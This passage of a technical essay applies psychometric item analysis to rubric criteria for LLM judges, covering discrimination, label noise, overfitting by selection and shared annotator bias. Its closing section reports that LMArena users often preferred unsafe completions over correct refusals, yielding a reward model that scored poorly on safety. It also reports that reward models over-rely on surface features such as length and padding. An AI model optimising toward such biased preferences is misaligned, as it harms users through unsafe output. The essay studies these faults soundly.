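| 1 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 |

Doubling a criterion's discrimination, *a*, makes it four times as informative about responses whose quality exactly matches its difficulty. For responses two units above or below that level, the steeper criterion is less informative, because nearly all pass or nearly all fail. A developer therefore needs criteria whose difficulty matches the responses being compared, even when *a* is high.

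Information adds up across criteria, and the standard error of a quality estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Ten well-matched criteria with *a* = 1 give a total of 2.5 and a standard error of 0.63. With *a* = 2 the standard error falls to 0.32.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows the model working under good conditions. To score search results, a judge applied the same five yes-or-no criteria to 150 documents for each of 649 queries, which makes 97,350 "examinees" for a five-item test. The criterion "Is its topic clearly related to the query's information need?" had a discrimination of 1.17 and a difficulty of −2.57, so even rather poor documents passed. The criterion about directly answering the query had a discrimination of 1.16 and a difficulty of 0.71. The one about treating the topic in depth had a discrimination of 0.69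 and a difficulty of 4.12, so hardly any document passed. For a document of quality 0, the direct-answer criterion gives about 11 times as much information as the depth criterion.

The fitted values also predicted the judge's answers on datasets that Schmidt and colleagues left out of the fit, with 60.6% less error than predictions from each criterion's overall pass rate. Few rubrics for open-ended writing have nearly this much data, because most criteria apply to only one prompt.

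### Internal and external discrimination

All these statistics need some way of deciding which responses are "better". In a school exam it is usually the total score, so the statistics measure internal discrimination: whether examinees who pass this item also do well on the others. The alternative is external discrimination, which compares the item with something outside the test. For criteria, the usual outside evidence is preference labels, and a simple measure is

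*E* = share of pairs where only the chosen response passes − share where only the rejected response passes

The two kinds of discrimination can give opposite results. For example, the earlier question about the seasons might have eight answers, four long and four short, and a rubric with five criteria. Four of the criteria reward length: covering the topic in depth, giving several examples, adding historical background, and dividing the answer into sections. The fifth is that the answer gives the tilt of the Earth's axis as the cause. Every long answer passes all four length criteria, and every short answer fails all four. Three of the short answers name the tilt, but only one of the long ones does.

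To find the internal discrimination of "covers the topic in depth", we rank the answers by the other four criteria. The four long answers rank highest. All of them pass this criterion and none of the short ones do, so *D* is 1.00, the highest possible value. For the tilt criterion, the long answers again rank highest, but only one of the four passes, compared with three of the four short ones, so *D* is −0.50.

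Suppose annotators compare each long answer with each short one, which makes 16 pairs. They choose the accurate answer if only one is accurate, and otherwise split evenly between the long and the short answer.

| Criterion | Internal discrimination (*D*) | External discrimination (*E*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers the topic in depth | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Names the tilt of the Earth's axis | −0.50 | 0.63 |

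A developer who followed the testing programme's rules would delete the only criterion that checks whether the answer is true. The remaining four criteria would then agree perfectly, so the rubric would appear to have improved.

Exam boards run less risk of this because experts write the items to a blueprint and other experts review them. If most items are about algebra, the total score is a reasonable measure of algebra, and an item that conflicts with that score is probably faulty. Nobody has established that most criteria in a pool from a language model measure the intended quality, and the pool may well contain a dozen versions of "thorough". Internal discrimination can still catch muddled criteria and ones that the judge applies at random, since neither kind will agree with the other criteria.

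External discrimination avoids the circularity, but it is only as reliable as the labels. If the annotators had preferred long answers, "covers the topic in depth" would have scored well on both measures.

### What labels show about clauses: RubricOpt

Real preference data contain some of this length effect. *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) describes a training method in which a model learns from preference pairs while shown a rubric, and later rewrites parts of the rubric in response to its own failures. The rubric has eight clauses, each about one factor such as completeness or clarity. To measure how each factor relates to the preference labels, a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored both responses in 38,173 HelpSteer3 pairs from 0 to 4 on each factor, without knowing which response was chosen. The paper reports statistics similar to Auto-Rubric's coverage and precision, along with the average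 score difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

The chosen response was longer in 59.2% of pairs, so Chen, Wu and colleagues repeated the calculation on the 9,551 pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 164 characters.

| Factor | Pairs where the scores differ | Of those, chosen response scores higher | Average difference, all pairs | Average difference, similar lengths |
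| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 47.4% | 64.0% | 0.156 | 0.097 |
| Clarity and organization | 39.5% | 66.1% | 0.143 | 0.076 |
| Reasoning validity | 14.6% | 70.5% | 0.091 | 0.079 |
| Factual grounding | 14.9% | 66.4% | 0.087 | 0.094 |

Completeness and clarity seem to matter most over all pairs, largely because responses differ on them so often. When two responses differ in the validity of their reasoning, that difference predicts the winner more reliably than a difference in completeness or clarity does. Comparing only responses of similar length cuts the average difference by 38% for completeness and 47% for clarity, but only 13% for reasoning. It also moves factual grounding from last among the four criteria to a close second.

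Not all of the lost difference is bias. A complete answer often needs more words, so comparing only responses of similar length also removes some real differences in completeness. The scores are also rough. When another model compared responses on the same factors, it agreed with Qwen3-4B in an average of 74% of the cases where both had a clear preference, and in only 63% for clarity, one of the eight factors.

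The same paper also tests criteria against whether the model answered a benchmark question correctly, an external measure that doesn't involve preferences. Discrimination depended heavily on which model was answering. For Qwen3-4B, correct answers scored at least 0.15 points higher than incorrect ones on reasoning validity in five of seven benchmarks, but for the larger Qwen3-8B this was true in only one. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, correct answers scored 0.23 points higher than incorrect ones on completeness for the smaller model but 0.10 points lower for the larger. Each model scored its own answers, so some of the change may come from differences in how the models score. Still, a developer who measures a criterion's discrimination on one model's responses should be wary of assuming it will hold for the next model.

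RubricOpt keeps all eight clauses in the rubric rather than using these statistics to drop any. The model edits the clauses' wording when it doesn't cover a recurring failure. In the one controlled test of an edit, a stricter clause on factual grounding raised the score on a conversation benchmark from 6.42 to 6.83 and left BBH about the same (17.8% against 18.1%).

### Item analysis on a large pool: CalibratedRubric

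CalibratedRubric follows most of the procedure that a testing programme would use. Chen, Sun and colleagues applied it to 7,959 criteria for 534 tasks in finance, health, law and general writing. It first sorts tasks into four types, each with its own scoring rule. In decision-support tasks, for instance, criteria about actionable advice count five times as much as the others.

The next step filters criteria by whether judges agree. An earlier method kept a criterion only if every judge gave the same verdict on every system, and Chen, Sun and colleagues show why this works badly. If three judges each make independent errors 4.5% of the time, they will be unanimous on about 87% of verdicts. Testing more systems gives them more opportunities to disagree without making the criterion any worse, so its chance of being kept falls from roughly one in four with ten systems to 6.5% with 20 and 0.4%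 with 40.

CalibratedRubric replaces the strict rule with an estimate of how often the judges agree:

*q* = (1 + number of unanimous verdicts) / (2 + total number of verdicts)

At the strictest threshold the paper tests, a criterion needs a *q* of at least 0.80 to be kept. If the judges are unanimous on 13 of 15 systems, *q* is 14/17, or 0.82, which is enough. If they are unanimous on only 12, *q* is 0.76 and the criterion is dropped.

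On JudgmentBench, which has human labels for legal work, filtering criteria by agreement among judges raised the agreement between the judges' majority verdict and the human verdict from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The filter needs no human labels. But agreement among judges only weakly predicted which criteria matched the human verdicts, with a correlation of 0.127. The correlations were 0.589 and 0.558 in two sets of finance tasks, where the reference labels came from a language model. The JudgmentBench judges were also too lenient, passing responses 55.6% to 62.9% of the time compared with 47.1% for the human markers. If judges are all lenient in the same way, they will agree with one another and the filter will keep the criterion.

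The surviving criteria then go into the two-parameter model, with AI systems as the examinees. A greedy algorithm builds the final set by adding one criterion at a time. At each quality level *z*, it calculates

log(1 + *I<sub>S</sub>*(*z*))

where *I<sub>S</sub>* is the total information from the criteria chosen so far. It averages this over the range of quality and picks whichever criterion raises the average most. The logarithm makes repetition less valuable. At a level where nothing is yet informative, a criterion with information 1 adds log 2, or 0.69. A second such criterion at the same level adds only 0.41, so the algorithm tends to look for criteria that are informative about weaker or stronger systems.

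To test this, Chen, Sun and colleagues split the criteria into two random halves. They selected criteria from one half and checked how well the resulting ranking of systems matched the ranking from the other half. In financial decision support, with 15 systems, the algorithm needed 49 criteria to reach a rank correlation of 0.95, while random selection needed 131. For financial tasks about weighing evidence, it needed 28 and random selection needed 51. Most of the advantage seems to come from choosing informative criteria, since the greedy refinement did only slightly better than taking the criteria with the most information. That difference was clear only in those two finance sets.

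This does reduce the judging needed, but it shows only that 49 criteria can reproduce the ranking produced by other criteria from the same pool. If that pool mostly rewarded length, the 49 criteria would reproduce a ranking by length. The paper does compare system rankings with a human ranking in finance, but only to test its scoring rules for different task types. The correlation was 0.883 both with those rules and with plain yes-or-no scoring.

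It is also doubtful whether the method can identify which criteria discriminate best. Chen, Sun and colleagues compared the two-parameter model with a simpler one in which all criteria have the same discrimination and differ only in difficulty. The simpler model did better in five of the six datasets on both of two standard measures that penalize extra parameters, and the measures gave conflicting results on the sixth, JudgmentBench. The paper therefore attributes the gains to matching difficulty to the systems and covering the range of quality. The fit also allows only positive discrimination, so a criterion that better systems tend to fail gets a low value instead of a negative one.

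The paper reports other limits. The agreement filter needs at least three judges to add anything. Judges trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, which inflates their apparent agreement. In financial decision support, where the 49 criteria did well, the model fitted badly for more criteria than in other sets (misfit ranged from 0.2% in the best set to 18.9% in the worst). No selection method can add a standard that is missing from the pool.

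### What few systems do to the estimates

The trouble with estimating discrimination is mainly a shortage of examinees. Take the criterion from the start, which 90% of strong responses and 40% of weak ones passed. With 30 responses in each group, the standard error of *D* is

√(0.9 × 0.1/30 + 0.4 × 0.6/30) = 0.105

which gives a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 0.71. With only five responses in each group, the standard error is 0.26, and the interval runs from roughly 0 to 1. The criterion could be useless or perfect. (The formula is crude for such small groups, but the conclusion isn't.)

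Correlations have the same problem. When there is no true relationship, a sample correlation has a standard error of about 1/√*n*, which is around 0.03 for a thousand students but 0.26 for 15 AI systems. A cut-off of 0.05 would therefore be meaningless on most leaderboards. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, lists small samples of models among the main obstacles to using psychometrics on AI. Its public archive of results from existing benchmarks covers 444 models, but each dataset has results for between 11 and 252 of them.

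The two-parameter model can fail more severely when a criterion separates systems perfectly, such as when the five best of ten systems pass and the five worst fail. A steeper curve always fits such data better, so the estimate of *a* grows without limit, and a selection rule based on information will choose that criterion first. CalibratedRubric prevents this by assuming in advance that *a* is probably between about 0.4 and 2.7, but with so few systems, the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

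Pooling many responses from each system adds rows to the table, but responses from the same system share its tendencies. Ten systems with 100 responses each therefore provide much less information than 1,000 unrelated examinees.

### Overlapping criteria and recursive rubric decomposition

Two criteria that mean nearly the same thing violate the item response model's assumption of local independence. Each predicts the other almost perfectly, so both appear to discriminate strongly, and the model's quality scale can end up measuring what they share instead of quality. The model also counts their information twice. If a criterion has information 1 and the rubric contains an exact copy, the calculated total is 2 and the standard error is 0.71, when both should be 1.

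How serious this problem is depends on the rubric. In the search rubric, Schmidt and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.60 between criteria, which fell to a mild 0.12 after they accounted for each document's overall score. Chen, Sun and colleagues expect dependence between criteria that judge the same response, but they leave the standard test for it to future work.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, work out what overlap costs. Suppose *m* criteria each point slightly towards the better response, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. In their upper bound on the judge's error rate, those criteria are worth only

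*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 criteria are worth 3.0, and no number of further criteria can bring the total above 3.3. Adding a new kind of criterion helps much more than adding another version of an old one.

Their method, recursive rubric decomposition, tries to produce such a set in four steps:

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes criteria.
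2. If more than two of the eight responses pass a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "Explains the science well" might become "names the tilt" and "explains why the hemispheres have opposite seasons".
3. Filters remove criteria that repeat others and criteria that are misaligned, meaning that they favour the wrong response. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals.
4. The remaining criteria receive weights that count overlapping ones for less.

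The second step is a difficulty rule that classes any criterion with a pass rate above 25% as too easy. The rule does not depend on which responses pass, so the model could keep splitting a criterion until it describes a quirk of one sample answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on the repetition filter and the stopping rule to limit it.

The misalignment check tests external discrimination without using preference labels. It drops a criterion that favours responses from Llama3-8B, a small model, over those from the much stronger GPT-4o. This is a sensible rough guide, but it could easily keep a criterion that rewards polish, since stronger models' responses also tend to be more polished. Shen and colleagues warn that the check can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and they recommend switching it off or replacing it in those areas.

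The weights come from the correlations between criteria, which can be estimated without labels. Suppose a rubric has three criteria. Two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with both. If the weights are scaled so that the third gets 1, the near-duplicates get 0.73 each, or 1.45 together, which reduces the double counting but doesn't remove it. If all three criteria predicted the label equally well, the ideal weights for the pair would be 0.53 each.

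Shen and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o as the judge on 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench and on a larger set of human preferences called PPE.

| | JudgeBench | PPE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Criteria written with sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
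| Recursive decomposition, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The full method did best on both. With 350 pairs, the standard error of each JudgeBench figure is about 2.4 points, so the separate steps from 66.8% to 70.0% to 73.3% are less certain than the overall gain. The experiments don't remove the misalignment filter on its own, so its contribution is unknown. Accuracy on JudgeBench also depended on the choice of sample responses. It was 73.3% with samples from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell to 60.3% when the small model Llama3.1-8B replaced Gemini. This may be because criteria that separate a good answer from a bad one are little use for separating two good ones.

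### Can a model predict which criteria discriminate?

If a language model could predict from the wording which criteria discriminate, developers would not need a large sample of responses. The best evidence on this comes from school-style tests. Chen, Li and colleagues gave 42 language models 793 multiple-choice questions from Cambridge English reading tests, along with the passages, options and correct answers. They asked the models to estimate how well each question discriminated among real students, which was already known. They ran each model with four versions of the prompt, three of which told it to play a weak, average or strong student.

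The estimates had almost no correlation with the true values among questions at the same level of English, with a median of 0.012. The best of the 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.172, but the researchers picked it out after seeing all the results. Examples with known values taught the models the usual range of the numbers but did not improve their ranking of questions within a level.

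Having the models take the test worked somewhat better. Chen, Li and colleagues treated each combination of model and prompt as a student and calculated item-rest correlations from the answers, which correlated at 0.231 with the true values. Nearly all the signal came from differences between models. When they used the four prompts with a single model, the correlation averaged −0.006, and models playing strong students scored only 0.56 percentage points higher than the same models playing weak ones. So a developer who has too few examinees can't easily make up the shortage by asking one model to play many different students.

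Maeda and Lu found something similar when they trained a model to predict from an item's text whether the testing programme would reject it. The model did fairly well, ranking a rejected item above an accepted one 80% of the time. But its predictions correlated with difficulty (−0.30 with the proportion correct) and barely correlated with discrimination (−0.07).

This evidence is about human students answering exam questions. Models may predict how AI responses fail better than they predict students' mistakes, and a criterion is simpler than a reading question with four options. But there is no good reason to trust a model's claim that its criterion separates better responses from worse ones. The estimates from students' answers suggest a more modest use, which is choosing what to review. If reviewers checked the fifth of the Cambridge questions with the lowest item-rest correlations among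 the models, they would find 41% of the questions that discriminated poorly among students, about twice as many as by checking the same number at random.

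## How much of a criterion's apparent accuracy can come from noise?

External discrimination compares a criterion with preference labels, so any fault in the labels affects the result. Researchers use "label noise" for every departure of labels from quality, but these departures have different causes. An annotator who misclicks or skims makes a random error, and would probably choose differently on another day. Annotators may also share a taste for some surface feature, such as length or tidy headings, whether or not it makes the response better. Other labels reflect real disagreement. If one parent wants a short explanation of the seasons and another wants a thorough one, no single label is right for both.

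Collecting more labels can help to tell these apart:

| | Same annotator, same pair | Another annotator, same pair | Same annotators, new pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random error | The label often changes | The label often changes | Errors fall in new places |
| Shared taste | The label stays | The label stays | The taste has the same effect |
| Real disagreement | The label stays | The label may change | Each person's preferences have the same effect |

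Many datasets lack these extra labels. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tried to compare groups of annotators in four public datasets but could do so in only two. In one of the other two, no two people had labelled the same pair, and the other contained only combined scores, with no record of who gave them.

### How often people agree

The most direct way to measure random error is to ask the same people twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants judge the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" ratings were so unreliable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the participant had called one response "much better".

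To turn agreement into an error rate, suppose that each pair has one right label and that annotators err independently with probability *e*. Two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

An agreement of 68% gives an *e* of 0.20. This estimate is rough because with only 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for *e* runs from about 0.12 to 0.31, and because some of the changes may have been to or from "about the same", which the formula does not account for.

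Other studies compare labels from different people. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online participants judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset, and compared their choices with the existing labels. Wu also cites how often the dataset's own researchers agreed with its annotators. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automatic way to generate preference data, measured agreement between annotators on 300 prompts. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build a very large preference dataset, people relabelled pairs without help from language models, and the paper gives two figures for how often the new labels matched the original human ones.

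| Comparison | Agreement | Implied *e* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same people after three days | 68.0% | 0.20 |
| Wu's participants and existing HH-RLHF labels | 56.1% | 0.33 |
| HH-RLHF researchers and annotators | 63% | 0.25 |
| Annotators in *TaP* | almost 80% | 0.11 |
| New and original labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 76% and 81% | 0.14 and 0.11 |

Only the first row isolates random error, since the others mix it with real disagreement. None of them detects shared taste, which increases agreement between people. An *e* of 0.25 is reasonable for a worked example, but a carefully collected dataset may have less than half that much error.

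Hiring better annotators may not solve the problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified evaluators struggled to stay consistent when comparing complex, high-quality responses. Their choices were sometimes not transitive, so an evaluator could prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A.

Jha's main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two ordinary crowd workers and two experts. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of them, counting ties as a separate verdict. In the 2,885 comparisons where the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups still named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats this rate as a minimum, because comparisons on which each group agrees internally are probably easier than the rest.

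Random error could explain much of this apparent difference between what crowd workers and experts want. If all four annotators erred independently on 18% of pairs, and there were no ties, two unanimous groups would still name opposite winners about 9% of the time. There may also be real differences between the groups. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) cites several analyses which found that most disagreement in language annotation comes from systematic causes, such as ambiguity, rather than carelessness.

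These disagreements cancelled out when Jha averaged over all the comparisons to rank six AI models, and labels from experts and crowd workers produced the same ranking. But a criterion written from one pair doesn't benefit from averaging, so a dataset that is good enough to rank models can still be a poor source of explanations for individual comparisons.

Labels from language models have their own problems. *TaP* reports that its model annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which may mean that they make fewer errors or that they make the same ones. Jha found that three open-weight judges reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order of the two responses was swapped. All three also agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The judges may share the crowd workers' preferences, or the experts' labels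 may be noisier.

### Which features predict preferences

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searched seven datasets for features that separate chosen from rejected responses, without specifying the features in advance. The researchers embedded each response and calculated the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, then reduced each difference to an average of four features out of 32. A language model described each feature in words based on examples. Finally, a regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen when the two responses were equally long.

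Some of the effects were very large:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Answers directly and on topic | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
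| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |

Answering on topic is surely part of quality, but using bullet points is more doubtful because they suit some answers and break up others. The sustainability result is the most instructive for anyone who writes criteria from labels. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain it. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and concluded that the responses had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. A model that read a few dozen of these pairs might easily write the criterion "does not dwell on environmental concerns", which would predict labels well in this dataset but would be absurd for a question about recycling.

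Movva and colleagues point out that the features may not be what caused people's choices. The study also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so accuracy probably matters more in the full datasets than these results suggest. Still, the features captured on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, even though the embeddings behind them probably don't encode whether a response is correct. A criterion writer can therefore match many labels on subjective questions without checking any facts.

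Movva and colleagues held length constant because its influence is already well known. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier studies that found longer responses over-represented among the chosen ones, and that controlling for length substantially changed model rankings. It also cites a finding that agreeing with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference. The size of the length effect varies widely. It was clear in the HelpSteer3 pairs that RubricOpt analysed, but in the data for *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

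Models can exaggerate these tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features were unevenly distributed between chosen and rejected responses in the training data of widely used reward models. When the researchers added such features to existing responses without otherwise changing the content, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, the models relied on the features too heavily.

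Shared taste is hard to remove by collecting labels more carefully. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government website where people compare chatbots, argues that many of these effects come from ordinary human judgment rather than annotation errors. An attentive annotator who likes headings will still choose responses that have them. Developers also can't simply stop length from predicting the winner. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes attempts that lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour a longer answer, presumably because some of those prompts need one.

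Movva and colleagues also provide better evidence of real disagreement than a single comparison between two groups can. In Community Alignment, where the same person often labelled many pairs, they estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, despite a strong overall preference for lists. Preferences also conflicted between datasets, since flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

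### Selecting on chance

Psychologists knew about the danger of selecting items on noisy data long before AI judges existed. In "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney", a short article from 1950, Edward Cureton selected test items on meaningless data and found that the resulting test had high apparent validity. *A longstanding principle in statistics* (Gelman, 2009) quotes a summary by the psychologist Hal Pashler, who says Cureton was asking how to interpret a validity figure computed on the same data used to select the items. Pashler had seen the same problem in brain imaging, where researchers picked out the small regions that correlated best with some trait and then reported how strong the correlation was.

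Suppose a developer has 50 preference pairs and 1,000 worthless criteria, each of which favours one response in every pair at random. The number of labels that a criterion matches then has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5. The developer keeps every criterion that matches at least 32 labels, or 64%. Each criterion has a 0.0325 probability of reaching that threshold by chance, so the developer keeps about 32 of the 1,000. The best of them will probably match 36 labels, or 72%.

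Combining the surviving criteria makes them look much more accurate. On average, each matches 65.8% of the 50 labels. Suppose the developer takes 21 of them and decides each pair by majority vote. Because the criteria are independent, they tend to be wrong on different pairs, and the chance that at least 11 of the 21 match a given label is 93%. The resulting rubric reproduces about 47 of the 50 labels. On new pairs, it is right 50% of the time, because each criterion matches the correct label only by chance.

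More pairs reduce the problem. Here the developer always tries 1,000 worthless criteria, keeps the best 32 and takes a vote of 21:

| Pairs used for selection | Best single criterion | Majority vote | Majority vote on new pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 72% | 93% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 63% | 50% |
| 34,800 | 51% | 52% | 50% |

Real criteria overlap, so a vote among them would gain less than this, but a language model can also propose far more than 1,000 of them. The training set of Support Vector Rubrics has roughly as many pairs as the last row, so worthless criteria that fit by chance pose little risk to that method. The risk is much greater for the methods that test a rubric on one pair, because half of all worthless rubrics would pass. Even if a writer's ten independent attempts are all worthless, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or 99.9%.

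Even with a longer list of responses, a rubric can easily pass the test by chance. In OpenRubrics, a list of four responses yields six pairs. Liu, Xu and colleagues accept a rubric if the judge gets at least half of the pairs right, then discard the pairs it got wrong. If the six verdicts were independent, guessing would pass that threshold 66% of the time, and the rubric would appear to be right on every remaining pair.

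### Cross-validation

Selecting items by their correlation with an outcome, known as empirical keying, is still a respectable method in psychology, provided that researchers test the result on different people. Elleman, McDougald and colleagues (2020), in *That Takes the BISCUIT*, describe a modern version that resembles the procedures behind the MMPI, a personality questionnaire from the 1940s. They had answers to 135 personality items from 78,828 people and wanted to predict five outcomes, including smoking, sleep quality and educational achievement. They set aside a quarter of the people as a test sample and used the rest as follows:

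1. Divide the people into ten parts and leave one part out.
2. In the other nine parts, correlate every item with the outcome. Keep the *N* items with the strongest correlations and give them equal weight.
3. Measure how well this short scale predicts the outcome in the part left out.
4. Repeat until each part has been the one left out, and average the results.
5. Do this for every *N* from 1 to 135, and build the final scale with the *N* that predicted best.

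The researchers still need the test sample because they used the left-out parts to choose *N*. They must also select the items again in every round. If the developer with 50 pairs had picked the 32 surviving criteria before dividing the pairs into parts, the worthless rubric would still have scored about 93%, because every pair had already helped to select the criteria. The model that writes learned criteria also reads pairs, so the held-out pairs must be ones that neither that model nor the filter has seen.

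Step 2 uses equal weights as a precaution against overfitting. Elleman and colleagues explain that the weights that best fit one dataset overfit it, and that equal weights often predict new data better. Equal weights worked badly for Support Vector Rubrics, but that method had many thousands of pairs to learn better weights from. A developer with 50 pairs would probably do better with equal weights.

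Fifty held-out pairs are more than enough to show that a rubric with an apparent accuracy of 93% actually performs at chance, but too few to distinguish a useless criterion from a modestly good one, because the 95% interval around 50% accuracy runs from 36% to 64%. Narrowing that interval to three percentage points on either side takes about 1,070 pairs.

### The accuracy ceiling

On new pairs, random label errors make a good criterion look worse than it is. Let *q* be the criterion's true accuracy, meaning how often it favours the better response, and let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong. The criterion matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

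observed accuracy = *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*

If a quarter of the labels are randomly wrong (*e* = 0.25), a perfect criterion scores 75%. One that is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%, and one that is right half the time scores 50%. True accuracies between 50% and 100% therefore appear as scores between 50% and 75%. If Auto-Rubric's labels were this noisy, the 65.1% precision of its clarity theme would correspond to a true accuracy of about 80%.

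Accuracy above the ceiling is also a warning sign. If a rubric scores 90% on labels with an error rate of 25%, either the estimated error rate is wrong or the rubric is reproducing the errors. The criteria have probably fitted the noise if the score comes from the pairs the developer used to select them. If it comes from held-out pairs, the rubric and the annotators probably share a bias.

The assumption of independent errors is often doubtful. Annotators are more likely to choose wrongly when two responses are close in quality, and criteria tend to fail on the same pairs. To test how much the placement of errors matters, Wu swapped some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the smaller model's signal and reversed 40% of its preferences. Swapping the same number on the clearest pairs reversed only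 23%.

Wu's experiments also give a reason not to rely on accuracy alone. When 10% of the labels were swapped at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. For the smaller of two models, accuracy stayed above 61% until more than 30% of the labels were wrong. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was much more sensitive. It halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about preferences, but the correlation between the model's scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A model trained on pure noise may therefore still seem to apply a consistent standard.

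### What a consistency filter does to wrong labels

If a wrong label makes it harder to write a convincing rubric, a consistency filter will remove wrong labels more often than right ones. The outcome depends on two pass rates. Let *p<sub>w</sub>* be the share of wrongly labelled pairs whose rubrics pass and *p<sub>r</sub>* the share of correctly labelled pairs whose rubrics pass. After filtering,

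share of wrong labels = *e p<sub>w</sub>* / (*e p<sub>w</sub>* + (1 − *e*)*p<sub>r</sub>*)

Suppose 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the writer justifies wrong labels as readily as right ones, and 90% of each kind pass the filter, 225 wrong labels and 675 right ones remain. The filter has discarded 100 pairs, but 25% of the remaining labels are still wrong.

Now suppose that only half of the wrong labels pass. The filter keeps 125 wrong labels and 675 right ones, so the wrong share falls to 15.6%. A majority vote of three independent annotators who each err 25% of the time would give the same wrong share, and the developer could keep all 1,000 pairs. However, the extra annotators cost more, and they don't help with tastes that all three share. To get the wrong share below 4%, the filter would have to stop about 90% of the wrong labels.

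| Wrong labels that pass | Right labels that pass | Wrong share after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 25.0% |
| 50% | 90% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 3.6% |

The overall pass rate can be enough to show that a filter is weak. After revision, Auto-Rubric's rubrics reproduced 95.8% of its HelpSteer3 labels. If a quarter of all the labels were wrong, at least 83% of the wrongly labelled pairs must have passed, even if every correctly labelled pair passed too. Wrong labels would then make up at least 22% of those that passed. Before revision, when 86.1% of rubrics passed, that share could have been as low as 13%. Revision may therefore have made the filter less useful for catching label errors, even where it improved the criteria.

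A quarter may be too high for HelpSteer3. Nobody can calculate the separate pass rates without knowing which labels are wrong, but a developer can approximate them by swapping some labels on purpose and counting how many of the resulting rubrics pass.

### Why shared bias survives held-out pairs

Held-out pairs expose chance fitting because the coincidences that made a worthless criterion look good won't recur in them. They don't expose a taste that annotators share, because annotators who like long answers in the pairs used to write the criteria will like them in the held-out pairs too.

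Suppose annotators choose the better response in 60% of pairs and the longer one in the other 40%, and that length is unrelated to quality. A criterion that always favours the longer response matches half the labels in the first group and all of those in the second, or 70% overall. It will also score about 70% on held-out pairs, however many are used, even though it picks the better response only half the time. A criterion that picks the better response 75% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 65%. A developer who selected the criterion with the higher held-out accuracy would therefore choose the one based on length.

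Correcting for noise makes this mistake worse. In the example, 20% of the labels are wrong, so a developer might set *e* to 0.20 in the ceiling formula, which would then give the length criterion a true accuracy of 83%. That estimate is wrong because the formula applies only when the labels' errors are independent of the criterion, and here those errors are the reason for the criterion's apparent accuracy.

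Something like this happened with the dislike of refusals on LMArena. Movva and colleagues found that in many of the pairs involving refusals, one response correctly refused a harmful request and the other gave unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. A reward model trained on the labels scored 8.9% on the safety portion of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the pattern most strongly, the score rose to 46.2% with no measurable loss on other abilities. Held-out LMArena pairs could not have revealed the fault because the users who labelled them had the same dislike, so the researchers had to rely on their own judgment that the refusals were correct.

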